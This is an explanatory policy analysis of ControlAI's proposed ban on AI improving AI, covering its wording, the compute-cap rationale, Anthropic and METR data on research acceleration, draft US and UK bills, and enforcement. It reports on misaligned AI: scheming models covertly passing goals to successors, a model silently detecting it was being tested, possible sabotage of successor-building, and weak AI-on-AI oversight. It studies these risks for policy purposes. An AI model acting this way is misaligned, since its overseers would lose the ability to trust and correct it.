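# ControlAI's Proposed Ban on AI Systems Improving Other AI Systems

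## What does A Narrow Path forbid, and what does it allow?

*A Narrow Path* proposes a legal rule that would stop developers from using one AI system to build or improve another. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against security risks from advanced AI, published the paper in October 2024 as a plan to prevent superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years.

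The rule targets recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes as an AI system designing a better AI system, which designs a better one still, and so on. The idea was a futuristic abstraction for most of its history. Conitzer, writing in November 2026, thinks the programming, mathematical and research abilities of current AI make it plausible, and adds that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

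### The plan

Andrea Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, and Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, names him as the plan's lead author. Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) announced *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Their plan has three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety, is a set of laws and institutions that individual countries should adopt immediately, so that nobody can build superintelligence for 20 years.
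- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that the national rules survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers.
- Phase 2, Flourishing, is the scientific work of building powerful AI that stays under human control, including a way to measure intelligence.

Miotti explained the 20-year figure in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode of 25 October 2024. He called the number a forcing function. With a definite period in view, the authors had to ask whether their measures, taken together, would really hold for that long, and could not settle for measures that help a little. He also thought that governments would need most of the 20 years to set up new institutions and pay for the missing science. The plan's own estimate was that superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years, so the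 period outlasts even the slow end of the range. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group also worried about extinction, was sceptical of any fixed term in its *October 2024 Newsletter*.)

The ban belongs to Phase 0, where it is one of several safety conditions. ControlAI restated them as four prohibitions in a brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*:

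- No superintelligent AIs: no system may exceed human intelligence in general tasks.
- No unbounded AIs: nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- No environmental breakout: no system may be able to escape the computing environment in which its developer runs it, or reach outside systems to a degree that the regulator considers unsafe.
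- No AIs improving AIs: the subject here.

Miotti considers the last of these necessary because AI that improves AI could undo any other limits a government had set. One such limit, in ControlAI's brief, is a licence requirement for training runs above 10^25 operations. Developers count operations to measure compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Algorithmic progress means better methods that yield the same capability from less compute. Miotti's example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more training text. Developers who followed it got much better models for the same compute.

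If a new method halves the compute a given capability requires, a model that used to take 1.6 × 10^25 operations takes 0.8 × 10^25, and its developer no longer needs the licence, although the model is just as capable. Automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code and choose and run the experiments, might produce such methods much faster than people do.

### The wording

*A Narrow Path* distinguishes conditions from the policies that enforce them. "No AIs improving AIs" is a condition, meaning something that must be true for the plan to work. The policy is the law that would bring this about, and it is narrower. When a reader of the paper's forum post objected that the condition would be too unpopular to implement, the authors pointed to the policy in Phase 0, which they had limited to what they call "found systems". This account of the policy is based on the forum replies, Miotti's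 podcast interview and ControlAI's briefs, not on the Phase 0 text.

ControlAI's brief states the rule in one sentence: "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", with the qualifier "particularly those not directly written by humans". *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which ControlAI sent to the US government that March, repeats the sentence and explains that the rule is meant to prevent runaway development that humans cannot control.

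The sentence is loosely drafted. "Particularly" adds emphasis without setting a limit, so on a plain reading the rule also covers AI that people wrote by hand, which the authors say they meant to leave alone. "Those" could refer to the systems doing the improving or to the systems being improved. The same brief's summary of the regulator's powers also refers to prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement", which is much narrower. An engineer who asks a language model to speed up some training code is using one AI to improve another, but the process is not autonomous.

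ControlAI's sentence makes no exception for work that humans approve. In 2024, a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a similar-sounding red line that did. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that they wanted AI to be incapable of improving itself or another AI unless people had explicitly approved the work and were helping with it. A laboratory could comply with that rule by having its staff approve each step, though the same paper concedes that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

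### Found systems

ControlAI uses the term "found system" for an AI, such as a language model, produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people.

Programmers first write down a network, which is in effect a very long formula for predicting the next word of a text. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and these start out random. A training program then feeds text into the network, compares each prediction with the word that really came next, and computes an error, L. For every weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, that is, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

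new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. After the program has repeated it over an enormous quantity of text, the weights have values that predict well. People chose the formula, the data and the step size. Nobody chose the weights, and nobody can read off from them what the network will be able to do. The optimization found them, hence the name.

Miotti's reason for treating handwritten code and found systems differently is that somebody decided on each line of handwritten code and can usually explain what it is for. Developers cannot say in advance where a found system's abilities end, so he regards these systems as the most dangerous. The distinction also makes the rule less disruptive, since most of the world's software is not a found system and would be unaffected.

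It does not spare much of what people now call AI, though. Every modern language model gets its weights from gradient descent or a close relative of it, so every one of them is a found system. A reader put this to the authors on the forum, asking whether the definition took in ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI. On the definition as they gave it, the answer has to be yes. The authors had written that the measure touches "a very small subset of all AI activities", and what they had in mind was probably the activity of improving AI, not the number of systems that fit the definition. (How onerous that makes the rule is a question for later.)

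The definition depends on how a system was made, regardless of how powerful it is. A spam filter with a few thousand fitted weights is a found system, and so is AlphaFold, the protein-structure program Miotti cites as an example of AI whose abilities have known bounds. Neither would be illegal for that reason, because the ban applies to one found system improving another. People may still improve AI themselves. Miotti says explicitly that handwritten code may optimize other handwritten code. Such code must also be allowed to improve found systems, since the training program described above is handwritten code that does only that. The ban does not stop a language model from speeding up a payroll program, because the payroll program is not a found system.

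### Miotti's examples

The podcast's host, Gus Docker, pressed Miotti on particular cases. Miotti most clearly wants to prevent GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, from helping considerably with the development of GPT-5, its planned successor. A laboratory may still use AI to record and transcribe a meeting about AI development and then review the transcript. Miotti also said the policy does not cover the chip maker Nvidia using AI to design chips.

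A Narrow Path allows AI to design chips, even though better chips provide more compute, which leads to stronger AI. The ban doesn't cover chip design because a chip is not an AI system, and the plan deals with compute separately, through licences. Transcription is harmless because it only saves the researchers some typing, and they still do the research.

The case that matters most in practice falls between these. Docker described an OpenAI researcher who has a language model generate code and then uses that code to improve the company's systems. Miotti did not say whether the ban would forbid this. He called it a spectrum and said the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to a machine they do not understand. He acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI already said they were using their current models to speed up the engineers who build the next ones. He said the policy should rule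 out full recursive self-improvement, companies should have protocols against it and teach their employees that it is dangerous, and courts could handle the edge cases.

Courts need a standard to apply, and Miotti's remarks contain at least three. Under the definition, the test is whether one found system improved another. In the GPT-4 example, the test is whether the help was considerable, but Miotti doesn't indicate how much that is. "Full" recursive self-improvement suggests a closed loop with few or no people in it. These standards can conflict. If GPT-4 had written half the training code for GPT-5 under close supervision, the help would have been considerable, but there would have been no closed loop. A judge who applied the third standard would allow what Miotti names as the clear case for prohibition, so "considerable help" is the better guide to what he wants.

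The coding case also exposes a gap in the definition. ControlAI divides software into code that people write and programs that optimization finds, and code written by a language model fits neither category. An engineer can read it line by line, like handwritten code, but no person wrote it. If it counts as ordinary software, a laboratory could have a model rewrite its whole training program, run the result, and argue that only ordinary software had produced the new model's weights. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a court would presumably have to consider the model that wrote the code, as well as the code itself. The rule could then cover any use of a coding assistant in an AI laboratory, and its scope would again depend on how much help from a model it allows.

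### Four cases Miotti leaves open

Developers of language models routinely use one model in the making of another, and often no one is writing code with it at all.

The ban would forbid using one model to grade another's answers during training, which is a standard way of making chatbots helpful and polite. In the podcast, Miotti discusses one version of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compares it to training an animal with candy and a stick, but he does not mention that a model usually does the grading. People rate a sample of answers, developers train a second network to predict those ratings, and this network then scores a far larger number of answers. The scores determine how the first model's weights change. Both the grader and the model it grades are found systems, and the grading happens at machine speed, so the ban's definition clearly covers this method. ControlAI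 may well not have intended to outlaw it, but neither the brief's sentence nor Miotti's account exempts it. Developers could still use handwritten code to grade answers that a short program can check, such as sums or code that must pass fixed tests.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers training data written by a model. The older model produces text, people add the text to a collection, and a program written by people trains the new model on it. Whether the older model has "improved" the newer one depends on how indirect a contribution can be and still count. Miotti's test gives a clear answer only at the extremes. If GPT-4 had written most of the material from which GPT-5 learned to reason, that would surely have been considerable help, while a few hundred rephrased questions would not. Cases in between fall on a spectrum, where the test gives no clear answer. The sentence in the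 brief also doesn't distinguish between training on model-written text deliberately and doing so by accident. The public web now contains a lot of this text, so a developer who collects web pages will train on some of it without wanting to.

The wording of the ban covers distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The large model supplies the answers that the small model learns to reproduce, so one found system is helping to "develop" another. ControlAI wrote that its prohibitions should apply even to models below the regulator's compute thresholds, so a student who distils a model on a home computer would be breaking the rule. The ban's stated purpose gives less reason to forbid distillation, because the small model usually ends up weaker than the one it copies, and a chain of ever weaker copies is not runaway development. However, a copy that is nearly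 as good and needs much less compute to run gives its owner more capability for the same compute. Algorithmic progress undermines compute limits in the same way. Whether distillation conflicts with the ban's purpose would therefore depend on what the developer did with the copy.

Finally, it is unclear whether the ban covers models that run safety tests, for instance by sending another model thousands of trick requests to see which ones get a harmful reply. A tester that only produces a report changes no weights and resembles the transcription software that Miotti allows. But developers test models in order to fix them, and once they retrain a model on the failures the tester exposed, one found system has helped to improve another. Safety testing is mostly outside the ban if "improve" means making a system more capable, but inside it if the word means any change for the better. Neither the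 brief nor Miotti's interview settles which meaning applies. This matters for the rest of Phase 0 because the rule against unbounded AIs requires developers to show what their systems will not do, which would be harder if they could not use AI to look for failures.

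## Why forbid AI from improving AI, and does the evidence bear the reasons out?

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, traces the worry behind the ban to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. ControlAI uses this idea to argue both that AI that improves AI would get past any limit a government set and that people could not keep up with it.

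### Getting past the limits

Laid out step by step, Miotti's argument about limits is:

1. Governments control AI by setting limits, such as a cap on training compute.
2. If developers may use AI to improve AI, their systems will soon get past any such limit.
3. A limit that AI systems soon get past protects nobody.
4. So no other safeguard works without the ban.

One reader of the *A Narrow Path* forum post doubted the conclusion and suspected that the ban addresses few dangers that the plan's other conditions don't already cover.

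Premise 2 is the one open to question. It is most convincing for limits on inputs, such as compute. A rule about the result, such as the plan's prohibition on superintelligence, is harder to evade because it covers a superintelligent system however it was built. But a regulator would want to recognise such a system before it is finished, and Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that no science can yet predict what a given amount of compute and data will produce. He regards compute as the best available proxy, so in practice a government would enforce its rule about results largely by limiting inputs.

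The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^25 operations and never changes the cap, while methods become 3 times more efficient each year. After three years, a run at the cap achieves what would once have taken

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the compute.

Now suppose AI does enough of the research to double the pace. Two years of progress fit into each year, so efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year, and after three years the figure is

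9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

To keep capability at its starting level, the government would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 operations in the first case and 1.4 × 10^22 in the second.

The real rate was probably close to 3-fold a year before AI did much of the work of improving AI. Lermen cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which implies a gain of anywhere from 6-fold to almost 150-fold over three years.

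Lermen also reports that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every 7 months. Together, the two trends double effective compute every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). If a government froze computing capacity, only the 8-month trend would remain. If AI then doubled the pace of that trend, effective compute would double every 4 months, almost as fast as before the freeze.

However, people can also get around compute caps. Human researchers came up with both of Miotti's own examples, the Chinchilla scaling laws and OpenAI's o1. The latter is a 2024 model that gains ability by using more compute when it answers, which a cap on training doesn't count. If methods kept improving threefold each year, they would improve about 3.5 billion-fold over the plan's 20 years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a far smaller gain would make the original cap useless. Another reader of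 the forum post said the plan's main weakness is that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms.

A government would therefore have to keep lowering its cap even if everyone obeyed the ban. Whether the ban is necessary depends on how much AI speeds up progress. A regulator who reviews the cap once a year would have to cut it to a third at the old pace and to a ninth at double the pace, which is unpleasant but possible. At 20 times the old pace, the regulator would have to divide the cap by more than 3 billion each year, and annual reviews would be pointless.

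### Keeping up with the machines

Miotti's other argument would matter even if governments had no compute caps:

1. People control AI development only while they can follow what is changing.
2. They already understand found systems poorly.
3. If found systems improve one another at machine speed, the changes will come faster than people can study them.
4. So people will lose control of AI development.

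Lermen puts numbers on the third premise. He imagines 10,000 AI systems doing research, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about 10^12 tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time can read about 10^8 words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of these systems grows with the world's computing capacity, the share falls to about one millionth within four years.

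The head of a large human laboratory doesn't read everything either, but relies on summaries from people she trusts. Lermen replies that at this scale AI would have to write the summaries, and that developers do not yet know how to build an AI overseer they can rely on. He also expects people to stop checking carefully once the first few rounds of results look fine, as they do with other kinds of automation.

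He adds that the process would feed itself. If C is an AI system's ability to do AI research, and progress is proportional to that ability, then

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt),

where k is a constant. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time, and AI progress has looked roughly exponential for years without AI doing the research. Lermen sees a difference in kind, because human researchers do not become smarter or faster as their models improve. But the equation is an assumption. Write it as dC/dt = kC^p, and everything depends on p. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is Good's explosion. If good ideas get harder to find quickly enough, p is below 1 and each doubling takes longer.

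Lermen's third argument is that automation would favour capability research over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. An automated researcher can improve quickly at whatever a computer can score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty is much harder to score, especially when models can detect that they are being tested. Lermen reports that researchers examining the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found signs in 29% of test transcripts that it had detected the test, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%.

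One experiment seems to contradict Lermen, but its result is more or less what he would predict: AI can speed up the parts of alignment research that people know how to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes Claude agents working on the alignment problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen a problem with a numerical score and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

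Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a danger other than speed, which is that a system with goals of its own could pass them on to the successors it helps build. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, assumes that a developer uses a highly capable system for AI research, and that the system is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it pursues its own goals covertly. The map gives no probability for any of this, but Apollo points out that a developer could use a scheming system without knowing, because the system hides its intentions. Anthropic similarly raises the possibility that the rare misalignment its own models show today could compound as they build their successors. The ban would stop systems from passing on their goals this way whether or not anyone could detect the scheming, so Apollo's scenario is a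 better reason for the ban than the compute cap is.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic publishes more about this than most developers. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people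 are bad at estimating such things.

Anthropic's staff write 8 times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree with him, argues that if the code is as good as before, they must be doing more than twice as much research. Suppose that coding once took half of a researcher's time, and that each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write only twice as much code. Since the staff write 8 times as much, the need for thinking cannot limit research that strictly. Another explanation, given in a reply to Kwa, is that people now test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

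Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the researcher did 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

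Claude does much better once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up by the same factor. On its engineers' most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude judged whether it succeeded.

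### METR's outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the models themselves are improving, which is more directly relevant to the argument about limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

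The main measurement, an index that combines benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

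If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. A ban that the company fully obeyed would then have slowed it by about 40%. This is a rough calculation from an uncertain guess, but it is the best available indication of how much the ban would now slow a leading laboratory.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator would need to decide how fast to lower a compute cap. Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version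 Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

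A doubling is large, but it is not yet enough to make every other limit worthless, which ControlAI's argument about limits requires. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

The worry about humans keeping up looks better supported. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but the reviewer would have missed the rest, and relying on it means one AI system is checking another's work. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've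 been up to anymore".

### Bottlenecks and forecasts

Sceptics expect the acceleration to run into limits. An AI researcher with a new training method still has to test it, which takes chips, electricity and time. Anthropic accepts that hardware could be the constraint, and says that even fully automated research would go only as fast as compute and efficiency gains allow. A government that restricted compute might therefore also slow the experiments that lead to better methods, in which case the figure of 729 in the illustration above is too high. A cap on individual training runs would do little to slow those experiments, however, since a laboratory could still run thousands of small ones below it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

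Lermen cites a 2025 argument by Thorstad that such bottlenecks, along with finite data and diminishing returns to ideas, could prevent explosive growth. Some people in the industry still expect full automation soon. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen cautions that statements from commercial laboratories need context, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can give AI the judgement to choose research problems. A long delay would give governments more time to prepare. But the plan's 20-year period, counted from 2024, ends in 2044, so full automation could arrive ten years after Clark's date and still fall within it.

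### Would an AI want a better successor?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether the self-improvement loop would start at all. Salib, a law professor, argues that if people have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, a goal-seeking AI, with or without feelings, has the same reason to avoid building one. For example, a system designed to make paper clips might build a more capable system to collect steel, and the new system might start dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Copying the original goal into the successor may not help, because if each system gets credit only for its own paper clips, the two become rivals.

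Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger in doing so, and to align the improved version. He thinks AI will probably recognise the danger before it can solve the alignment problem, since people of ordinary intelligence already recognise it. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

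That condition limits how far Salib's argument applies to the ban. Salib asks what an AI would choose to do, whereas the ban targets developers who tell AI to improve AI. At Anthropic, for example, engineers set Claude's goals and Claude writes the code. Salib also says that people might build dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI.

Salib's argument is relevant to Apollo's threat map. A scheming system that wanted to pass on its goals would have to align its successor with itself, and Salib gives reasons to think it would find this as hard as people do. That offers little reassurance, because a system with good reason to fear its successor might sabotage the work if its developers told it to build one, and its supervisors would have to notice the sabotage.

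## Could the ban be written into law and enforced?

Legislators could write the ban into law, and by late 2026 members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament had proposed several versions of it. The ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because an inspector would have to find out whether a person or an AI system worked out how to build a new model.

### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules.

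The part of the bill closest to ControlAI's ban is the first of its six "precursor" traits, which Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

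Sanders and Casar would therefore ban a kind of system, whereas ControlAI would ban a way of using systems. A laboratory could own a model capable of AI research under ControlAI's rule, as long as the model never did any, but could not own it under the bill. However, ControlAI's rule would also cover a weak model that suggests a small fix to another model's training code. Such a model does not "greatly accelerate" anything, so the bill would not cover it unless it had one of the other traits.

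Schlangen objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, but the prohibition depends on the listed traits, not on that term. His more serious objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that the leading laboratories already have. Their press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before may or may not amount to "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Schlangen points out, "automate" has no such qualifier.

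A company's lawyers could reply that the trait is the capacity to automate the process of AI research, and that by METR's account AI could not yet do the most important parts of it alone. A court could rule either way, so engineers would have to work under that uncertainty, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists maximum penalties of 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

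Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen publicly. Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI, but that doesn't address Schlangen's objection, which is about the most capable models. The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, since a bill meant to pause advanced AI could be expected to cover the leading models.

Casar has since called for a shorter bill. He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. A skinny bill would need a good definition of what it bans even more than the larger bill does, because it would contain little else.

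Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is closer to a licensing scheme. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a summary of the bill that Khanna had shared with CNBC by late September, before he introduced it. According to the summary, the bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement and any model that alters its own basic goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. The prohibition would last until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity. It would probably not cover an engineer who asks a model for training code, though the summary leaves this unclear.

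### ControlAI's own draft

ControlAI has also drafted bills for the UK and the US, according to its *Direct Institutional Plan*. There is no public sign that the US draft became the Sanders bill or Khanna's. The nonprofits Stan lists among Khanna's advisers are METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, not ControlAI.

ControlAI wrote the UK draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026, but its text may differ from the earlier draft discussed here.

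ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* keeps the ban but changes it a great deal. It would make it a crime to engage intentionally in "automated AI research and development", which it defines as the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent while "acting with material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if two things are true:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
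- No person specified or approved these before each material stage.

Human approval therefore makes the research legal. The sentence in ControlAI's brief has no such exception, and adding one brings the group close to the red line that scientists proposed in 2024. If OpenAI's staff had approved every stage in advance, GPT-4 could have done most of the work on GPT-5 without anyone committing this offence. Yet Miotti's clear example of what should be prohibited was an AI giving considerable help of that sort.

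Much then depends on what counts as approval. ControlAI's draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its section on dangerous skills such as hacking. The section on automated research lacks those words, so a defendant could argue that clicking a button counted as approval. ControlAI could easily add them, but a court would still have to decide whether an engineer who approves her fiftieth plan of the day is really directing the work.

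The draft settles some cases that Miotti left open. Producing training data and designing reward mechanisms both count as AI research, so the offence covers a model that does either with material autonomy. A network that only scores answers by a method people chose in advance is probably not covered. Chip design also counts as AI research, even though Miotti said the ban would not stop Nvidia from using AI for it.

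Applied to three situations, the proposals give different results:

| Proposal | A model helps an engineer who approves each stage | AI agents choose and run experiments without approval | A model could automate research, but nobody uses it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's one-sentence rule | Forbidden on a plain reading | Forbidden | Allowed |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, unless its developer was aiming at automated research |
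| Sanders and Casar | Forbidden if the model could "greatly accelerate" research | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Khanna's summary | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden until the agency approves | Probably allowed, with a licence |

The UK bill has little chance of passing. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Its second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures against national-security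 risks.

### The regulator and its powers

In its brief for governments, ControlAI proposes to turn national AI safety institutes, which mostly study and test models, into independent regulators. Besides the licence for large training runs, the regulator would issue two others. Data centres and cloud providers with computing capacity above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the new product was significantly more capable.

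These thresholds fit together well for catching large training runs. A data centre running exactly at the compute threshold would need

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years,

to reach the 10^25 operations at which a training run needs a licence. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 12 times the threshold speed. Any single site that could complete such a run in a reasonable time would already be on the regulator's books.

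A developer that broke the ban could lose its licences and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete the developer's AI systems. An AI Safety Board could also order the shutdown of a model or application.

The UK draft is more detailed and harsher. It gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who may delegate them to a public authority. For automated AI research, an individual could get up to life in prison, the same maximum as for building superintelligence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant model weights, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. Beneficial intent would not be a defence.

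The Home Secretary could stop work before a trial by issuing a suspension notice. This requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work carries a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The draft also allows emergency directions without a suspected offence, but only in response to dangerous skills in a model, such as hacking or manipulation. Very fast automated research alone might therefore not be grounds for one.

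### Finding a violation

All these powers depend on someone noticing the offence. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and draws a lot of electricity, so a regulator can look for it from outside. A model that helps an engineer uses very little computing power or electricity, so it would be harder to detect this way.

As an illustration, suppose a model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token it produces, and performs about two operations per weight. Writing a million tokens for an engineer in one working day then takes

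2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 operations,

which a data centre at the licence threshold could do in two seconds. A thousand engineers working 250 days a year would use 5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.5% of a training run that needs a licence. Agents working around the clock would use far more. But a company that sells access to its models already runs them around the clock for customers, and from outside the building the two kinds of work look much the same.

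The evidence is therefore inside the company. To apply the UK draft's test, an inspector would need at least:

- the logs of what employees asked their models to do, and what the models did
- the code history, with a record of which changes came from a model
- the experiment records, showing who proposed each experiment, who approved it and when
- the origin of the training data and of the graders used in training.

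ControlAI would give inspectors wide access to such material. They could enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and test a company's models without the company watching. The Home Secretary could also order a company not to delete anything relevant. But the draft does not itself require AI developers to log how they use their own models, so there may be no logs to preserve. Compute providers must record their customers and, as far as they know, each customer's purpose, but "AI research" would be a truthful entry for both legal and illegal work. Khanna's summary is better on logging, since it would make it a crime for employees to disable it.

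Nobody could read all the logs of a large laboratory, but an inspector could sample them. If a fraction p of sessions break the rule, the chance that a random sample of n sessions includes at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one session in every thousand is illegal, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample at ten minutes per session would take 500 hours, about half the time METR's team had at Anthropic. Sampling would therefore work quite well against a company that routinely ignored the ban, but it would not find a small secret project. If 100 sessions among 10 million were illegal, the inspector would need to read about 300,000 to have the same chance. Long sessions by agents would also take far more than ten minutes to read, and a violation may be hard to recognise.

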